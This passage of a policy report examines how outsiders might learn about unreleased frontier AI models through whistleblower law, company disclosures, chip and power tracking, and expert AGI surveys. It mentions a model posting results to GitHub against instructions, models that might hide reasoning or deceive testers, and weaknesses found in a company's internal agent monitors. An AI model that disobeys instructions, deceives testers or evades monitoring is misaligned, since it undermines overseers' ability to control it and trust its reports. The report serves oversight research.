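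Employees may also know less than outsiders assume. Large companies divide up their work, so an engineer who sees a model misbehave in one test may not know that another team has fixed the fault. Some model behavior may be unclear to everyone. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. An employee who suspects that a model is hiding some of its reasoning can't see that part of it.

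### What the law protects

Anonymous sources are hard to check, but the law gives employees little reason to come forward by name. The table compares California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, with the European Union's rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
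|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
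| **To whom** | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress or the employer |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection since August 2026 | Not passed |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who saw OpenAI's model post its results on GitHub against instructions would have struggled to argue that this met that threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible. The new protection excludes engineers who train models but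 have no safety duties, as well as contractors such as the people who rated answers for Anthropic while its biological-weapons filters were off. SB 53 does require the largest developers to let eligible staff report anonymously inside the company, which meets part of one request in the Right to Warn letter.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, runs an online tool for anonymous reports. The EU rules cover more people than SB 53 does, but only for breaches of the AI Act, so they don't help someone who notices a danger the Act doesn't address. European employment protection would probably do little for a researcher in San Francisco with an American employer.

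The federal bill would fill the largest gap by protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger involves no illegal act. The existing federal law that uses this standard covers only government employees, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government, and they conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

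Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended coverage to contractors, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the original bill as covering them too. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in November. The House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If neither chamber acts before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce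 the bill again.

SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials or managers, but not interviews with reporters. EU law protects public disclosures mainly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Mills's sources would therefore probably have had little protection if she had named them, so their anonymity is only weak evidence that they were exaggerating.

Officials could also gather information directly. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal deployment. Congress could question employees sooner. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena power from 3 January. A confidentiality agreement does not generally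 excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena. A committee could question employees separately and under oath, then demand the test records they mention.

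## What outsiders can measure: company documents, chips and electricity

To judge how far an AI company has got, researchers and journalists can read what it publishes and measure things that are hard to hide, such as chips, buildings and electricity use, but they can't question its employees under oath.

### Scoring what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model on which people build products such as chatbots. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, including data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help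 from an AI agent. The agent found information the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, but missed information they had found on about eight. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average as a result.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of this fall comes from changes to the test, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made some stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing things they had published before, which is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 operations, but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also finds that frontier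 companies are disclosing less.

Frontier companies disclose less than the index's top scorers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to a middle group that averages 36, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three points.

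Outsiders can learn very little about secret models from these scores. Wan and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model it had already released, such as o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic. They came closest to covering unreleased models when they asked whether a company publishes a roadmap of upcoming models, features or products. A company could therefore score close to 100 while its staff used a much more capable model that nobody outside the company had heard of.

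### What companies say about internal use

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers internal deployment directly. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and used their own judgment to weight the 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got failing grades.

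The grades combine how safely a company behaves with how much it publishes, and the two are hard to separate. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the institute's survey. The experts also had serious complaints about its products, so the missing survey can't explain the whole drop, but nobody can say how much of it the survey does explain. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This measures agreement with a policy that a careful company might reasonably oppose.

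The institute's survey is more useful here than its grades. Only five companies answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute asked them whether outside experts tested a model before or after broad internal deployment, which it defines as normal use by many teams. OpenAI answered that the outside tests finished only after some period of broad internal use. One other company answered "before". The institute concluded that the risks of this period of internal use remain largely unassessed.

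The institute also asked whether each company had a written policy requiring it to tell the authorities about a model too dangerous to deploy under its own rules, even if it would never release the model. Google DeepMind quoted its policy, which says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments where this would help safety. One company said it had to notify a regulator, and another said it had no policy. The institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Without such a commitment, a company that discovers a serious danger in an unreleased model may tell nobody, and readers of its publications will not notice that anything is missing.

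The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth. Companies also control much of what outside testers can say. OpenAI told the institute that its testers need approval to publish the results of pre-release tests, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind has the final say over its model cards, the equivalent documents. METR, which tested models for OpenAI, has said that the company's redactions did not change its conclusions. This is reassuring about those tests, but readers know it only because METR was free to say so.

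### Late and missing system cards

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and that OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new public releases, though some people argued that the promise set no deadline. Still, for weeks outsiders did not know whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities.

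A system card published on time can also fail to show how dangerous a model is. OpenAI published tests of whether its 2024 model o1-preview could help someone make biological weapons. An independent analyst who studied the results could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

Company documentation in 2026 is better in some ways. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the general public. The Future of Life Institute said that five of the nine companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. These frameworks set out how the companies will handle dangerous capabilities. But companies still decide how much to document each model. Google DeepMind told the institute that the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention minor changes between the version it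 tested and the version it released. The company publishes full safety reports only for models it considers new flagships, most recently Gemini 3.0 Pro.

A company that never releases a model may never write a system card for it. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report instead.

Anthropic's stock-market listing added a prospectus to the public record. Any company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to give investors this document, which describes its business and main risks. Investors can sue if it misleads them, which makes it more dependable than a blog post. However, a prospectus only has to cover what would matter to an investor. An unreleased model would probably qualify if it could earn billions of dollars or lead to a lawsuit, but one that deceived its testers might not if nobody expected this to affect the company's finances. Lawyers also tend to describe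 risks in general terms, and a regulator can learn almost nothing about a particular model from a warning that models may behave in unexpected ways.

### A proposal for reporting on internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues list the questions they think companies should answer. They count a model as internally deployed if staff use it for work that shapes the company's own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, even if customers can use the same model. Stix and colleagues count only models that nobody outside the company can use. The broader definition makes sense because a released model can do more damage when it has access to the company's training systems than when it answers a customer's ordinary question.

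The questions fall into four categories. For each, Charnock and colleagues considered how disclosure could backfire and what companies could do about it.

| Category | What a company would report | How disclosure could backfire | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on tests of AI research skills; their share of the computing power used to run models internally | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up their own research | Tell auditors and regulators first, and publish a summary or wait before publishing |
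| **Usage** | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works; the public objects to how little people supervise the models | Publish an outline and give trusted outsiders the details |
| **Safeguards** | How the company monitors its models; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; results of tests for misalignment | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get around the safeguards | Redact public versions and send full ones securely |
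| **Governance** | Which uses are forbidden; who has access; how staff respond to worrying behaviour | The company avoids investigating itself, or excuses its practices by pointing to worse ones elsewhere | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks, partly because they already disclose some of this information. Anthropic, for example, has published its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. The risk of embarrassment is harder to manage. A confidential report protects a company from bad publicity, but a regulator may still find its safeguards inadequate, which is a reason for the public to want the report.

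For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues chose four questions that they think offer the most benefit for the least trouble:

- Which worrying behaviours do you monitor, and what will you do if you see them?
- How do the capabilities of your internal models differ from those of your public ones?
- What safeguards do you use on internal models?
- What share of changes to your training systems does a human expert review, and how?

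An honest answer about capabilities would let outsiders estimate the internal lead. The short list omits the question of who has access, which is in the full set. This omission matters if Stix and colleagues are right about the danger of concentrated power.

The tests that Charnock and colleagues recommend may also understate how far an internal model is ahead of a public one. They suggest RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which measures software engineering, but note that the best models may be approaching the maximum score on both. If a public model scored 95% and an internal one 97%, outsiders would see only a two-point gap, even if the internal model could do much harder work that neither test includes.

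Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The second condition matters because under a quarterly schedule alone, a new model could go unmentioned for almost three months, about twice as long as Anthropic took to announce Mythos Preview. But the company would judge for itself whether a change was significant, and Charnock and colleagues leave a more precise definition to later research.

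The largest problem is that outsiders can't easily check the answers. Charnock and colleagues admit this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. This deters a company only if it expects the truth to come out. Thousands of customers may notice if a company misdescribes a released model, but exposing a false description of an internal model depends on an employee, a leak or an inspection.

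### Counting chips

Chips are easier to check independently because other companies make, sell and ship them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development, including whether they could find undeclared chips. It uses counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions.

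Researchers can identify the owners of many more chips than they can locate. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, or three million chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government that searched harder and had access to private records should do better. Researchers can use permits and company documents to decide where to look, and satellite images to confirm what is there. Data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, which distinguishes them from warehouses.

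According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites may escape detection because far more ordinary buildings of similar size have to be ruled out. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer public records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous models come to need less computing power, finding hidden sites will become unworkable before the other parts of a treaty do.

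Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also thought tracking chips was more promising than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips when they leave the factory and check that they stay where their owners say they are. This would work much better for new chips than for the millions already sold.

### How large a project could go unseen?

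Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 100,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40% of that. The whole run comes to 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 operations.

Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The imaginary run is about eight times as large as Meta's and 15 times as large as OpenAI's. Both models are old by 2026 standards. Wan and colleagues found computing power to be among the subjects companies are least open about, so outsiders usually have to estimate the size of newer training runs from the same kinds of clues they would use to find a secret one.

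The imaginary project's 100,000 chips would need about 100 megawatts at one kilowatt per chip. A more generous allowance for servers, networking and cooling, 1.3 kilowatts per chip in total, would raise that to 130 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 100,000 American homes. That is at least ten times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The power company and the builders would also know about the project, and the neighbours probably would too.

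A chip count alone could not rule out such a project, because its 100,000 chips would be only 3% of the 3.4 million that Epoch AI attributes to smaller companies and unknown owners. But someone would probably notice the site because of its size. A site at the ten-megawatt limit could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in the same 90 days, somewhat more than the estimate for GPT-4 but probably far less than companies now use for their best models.

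Smaller sites will matter more as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, which is below the limit for reliable detection. But the largest companies would use the same improvements to build something better, so a small hidden project would be reproducing a three-year-old model. This is a serious problem for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, but it gives much less reason to think that an unknown group has secretly overtaken OpenAI or Google.

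These estimates are evidence against Barrat's worry about stealth companies. If a frontier model needs a site that uses as much power as a city, a company nobody has heard of is unlikely to build one. A way to build AGI with far less computing power would change this conclusion and make the chip counts much less useful.

### What a building can't reveal

A well-known company with several times the 100,000 chips in the example could train an unannounced model in a data centre that appears on its website. Those 100,000 chips are less than 1% of the chips that Epoch AI has traced to their owners. Satellite images would show the data centre's cooling equipment, and the electricity meter would show that the chips were busy, but neither would show whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

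Scher and Thiergart considered whether inspectors could work out what chips are doing from measurements such as power use. They thought this would probably be difficult if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors, but might become feasible if the inspectors also had temporary access to the code. A company might put less effort into deception than a government, but outsiders normally have no access to its code.

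Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check how a data centre uses its computing power. The data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to check the record. The owner would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days supply 216 million chip-hours. If the owner could account for all but ten million of these, the rest would allow about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors could then rule out a secret run of 3 × 10^26 operations, but not one two-thirds the size of GPT-4's. Rerunning the work would require computers that both the company and the inspectors trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

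Even perfect records of chips and electricity would measure the resources used in training, not the capabilities of the resulting model. A training run that fails uses as much electricity as one that succeeds. If developers become three times as efficient each year, two runs of equal size a year apart could produce very different models. Some differences in what people can do with a model also have no effect on the hardware used to train it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, took the same computation to train and differ only in their safeguards.

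Outsiders have fairly good ways to estimate how much computing power a company has, weaker ways to estimate how much of it went into one model, and no reliable way to infer from those estimates what the model can do. An analyst with perfect satellite coverage of Anthropic's data centres in July 2026 would not have known that Model 2 existed or that it was a modest step beyond Mythos 5.

Outsiders can learn what an unreleased model can do only by testing it, and for that they need access from the company. Charnock and colleagues report that companies have begun to grant it. In 2026, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their best internal models, which allowed it to assess the risks of internal deployment across several companies for the first time. A METR researcher, David Rein, also spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses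 to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses that counting chips could not have revealed.

Outside testers have to be sure that the company has given them the right model, and they need enough time to test it. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of testing models was at an early stage, so even a tester with full access might miss some important properties. Companies also take part in the arrangement with METR voluntarily. California's SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation, so a company with something to hide could decline.

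## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Legislators who can't test an unreleased model can still ask experts how close AGI is. But most experts who answer surveys work outside the frontier companies and judge AI by the same public models as everyone else. Their answers can show whether, and in what sense, informed people dismiss AGI, but are weak evidence about what the companies have already built.

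### Few researchers call AGI impossible

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only four of the researchers (3.9%) thought nobody could build such a system, while 22.3% thought it already existed. If the 103 were a random sample, the share of all researchers who think AGI impossible would very probably be below 10%. But people who answer a poll about AGI may take the idea more seriously than people who don't.

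*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey with a vaguer question. Its 4,260 respondents, who had all recently published papers on AI, answered in June and July 2024, and the results were published in March 2026. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who disagreed could still think AGI is possible but expect, for instance, that governments will ban it or investors will stop funding it. The survey also didn't define AGI, so respondents who gave the same answer may have had different systems in mind.

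### Dates for human-level AI

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. The group collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited to that round replied, and that 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

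The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

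| Source | Answers collected | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
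| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the institute's post instead requires beating the top human performance on most such tasks. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, so AGI in the usual sense could arrive well before the dates its respondents gave.

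A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the forecast dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they note that people answering about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. An official could cite the 2024 survey's date for occupations, 2098, to argue that there is plenty of time, or its date for tasks, 2042, to argue for urgent action.

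Forecasts depend on how a question is worded, even when the event is the same. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two groups. They asked one group how likely machines were to be able to do every task by certain years, and asked the other in which year the chance would reach certain levels. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference comes from the question.

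The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. After adjusting for this, someone who held all of the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%), with even odds in the late 2050s.

AI researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence have moved closer over time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected a 50% chance of it around 2040 to 2050, roughly 30 years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents in 2016 gave a date of 2061 and those in 2024 gave 2042, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

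Most of these experts therefore think AGI is some decades away. This is a mild form of the belief that AGI is remote, and it doesn't justify ignoring the subject. A legislator who fears a late law nine times as much as a needless one would act at a 10% chance that the law will be needed. In 2023, researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027.

### Scaling, breakthroughs and Salvaggio's charge

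The best-known evidence of expert doubt comes from a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. O'Donovan and colleagues recount that in the panel's survey of 475 people, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power.

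This question was about methods, not dates. A researcher may think AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to find one soon, particularly when thousands of well-paid people are looking. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the researchers held both views.

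In a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent. Why Do Policymakers Act Otherwise?*, Eryk Salvaggio used the AAAI result to argue that politicians are too credulous about AGI. His view reverses the argument that disbelief delays regulation, since it implies that governments are planning for a machine most specialists don't expect soon. But doubts about scaling are only indirect evidence that researchers think AGI is far off. AI Impacts' dates support him better, since 2042 is not imminent.

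His description of policymakers fits some governments better than others. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that people who fear AGI helped to shape AI policy under President Biden. Under President Trump, two of the most influential advisers dismissed these fears after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. David Sacks declared that the predictions of doom had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

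### Would it matter?

Few experts think advanced AI would be unimportant. LEAP asked its panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, with or without AGI. Superforecasters gave almost the same answer. Both groups' estimates had risen among people who had also answered nine months earlier.

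Experts are less sure that the effects would arrive suddenly. Grace and colleagues asked about a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument for this about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after it could do every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years.

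Few researchers name existential risk as their main worry about AI, but this does not by itself show that they dismiss the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Related categories such as alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) would add a few more points, though one answer could be counted in several categories.

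The 3% figure doesn't measure how capable respondents expect AI to become or how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who expects AGI next year may worry most about who will control it, and her answer would then count under concentration of power. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%. Someone could give that estimate and still worry more about fraud that is already happening.

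Researchers who think AGI is inevitable worry about different things from those who do not. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of the first group named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of the second, while 2% of the first group and 10% of the second named hype. They also object to AI Impacts' whole approach, arguing that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and that the organisation itself focuses on existential risk.

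People who specialise in AI risk sound more alarmed. An MIT-led study asked 272 of them to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, with anonymous feedback between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, and a large cyberattack might cause that without anything close to AGI. The sample also leans towards people worried about AI, since nearly 99% of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to the study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

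Experts who accept the risks still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### The question LEAP had to reword

LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. A forum writer called titotal, following up another reader's point, noticed that the institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous five years.

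A panellist's own probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. On average, she should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Anyone who read this as her own probability would think her much more confident of rapid progress than she is.

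Many panellists probably answered the simpler question by mistake. The full version, which described three scenarios, was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell which question each of the others was answering.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that researchers can score the forecast in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on other evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the report, but wanted the institute to ask experts directly what they expect and add a second question for scoring.

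The reader who first spotted the problem also objected that even the "slow" scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panellists who thought this too optimistic had no slower option, so the survey may make them look more confident in AI than they are.

LEAP's AGI forecast is open to titotal's criticism too, because it also concerns what the panel will agree on. An expert who expects her colleagues to keep raising their standard for AGI should give a later date than the one by which she herself expects AGI.

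### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Recent forecasts of AI's test scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuaLITY (understanding of long texts). It also reports that in November and December 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

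That miss is less dramatic than it sounds. As one commenter pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leading models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five of 15 right about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but it can't be ruled out, especially as companies test many models and people remember the best score.

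METR estimates the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when that length would reach eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

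From there, a model has to work for about 2.6 times as long to reach eight hours. That would take until about the end of October 2026 if the length doubled every four months, or until the autumn of 2027 if it doubled only once a year. Progress would have to slow considerably for the experts' date to be right.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. These are famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and each carries a million-dollar prize. If the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude counts as AI's work, AI solved one about 14 years before 2040.

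Experts have also expected too much of AI. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their predicted dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years. At other times their caution has been justified. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports predictions that twelve of its researchers wrote down before the experiment. Seven gave an AI agent at most a 30% chance of writing a paper that would satisfy the question's original researchers, and seven thought that if it failed, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgment. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers.

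Two papers are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible. A company can train a model towards a test with clear right answers, and experts seem to underestimate how quickly this works. Open-ended research has no such answers and is closer to what AGI would have to do, so experts' poor record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't prove that their dates for AGI are too late. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. Simon's failed forecast of 1965 shows that experts can also predict advances too early.

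### Narayanan and Kapoor, LeCun and Marcus

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Their case depends on distinguishing between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and fitting those products into organisations, which is slow. Factories took some forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and cite a program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tried it.

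If AI is adopted slowly, a laboratory could have a startling model for years before most people's work changed, which would give governments time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* accepts much of this argument, although the blogger who wrote it expects AGI much sooner than the argument's proponents do. He gives even odds that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them. Personal computers took about twenty years to reach most of the jobs for which they were invaluable.

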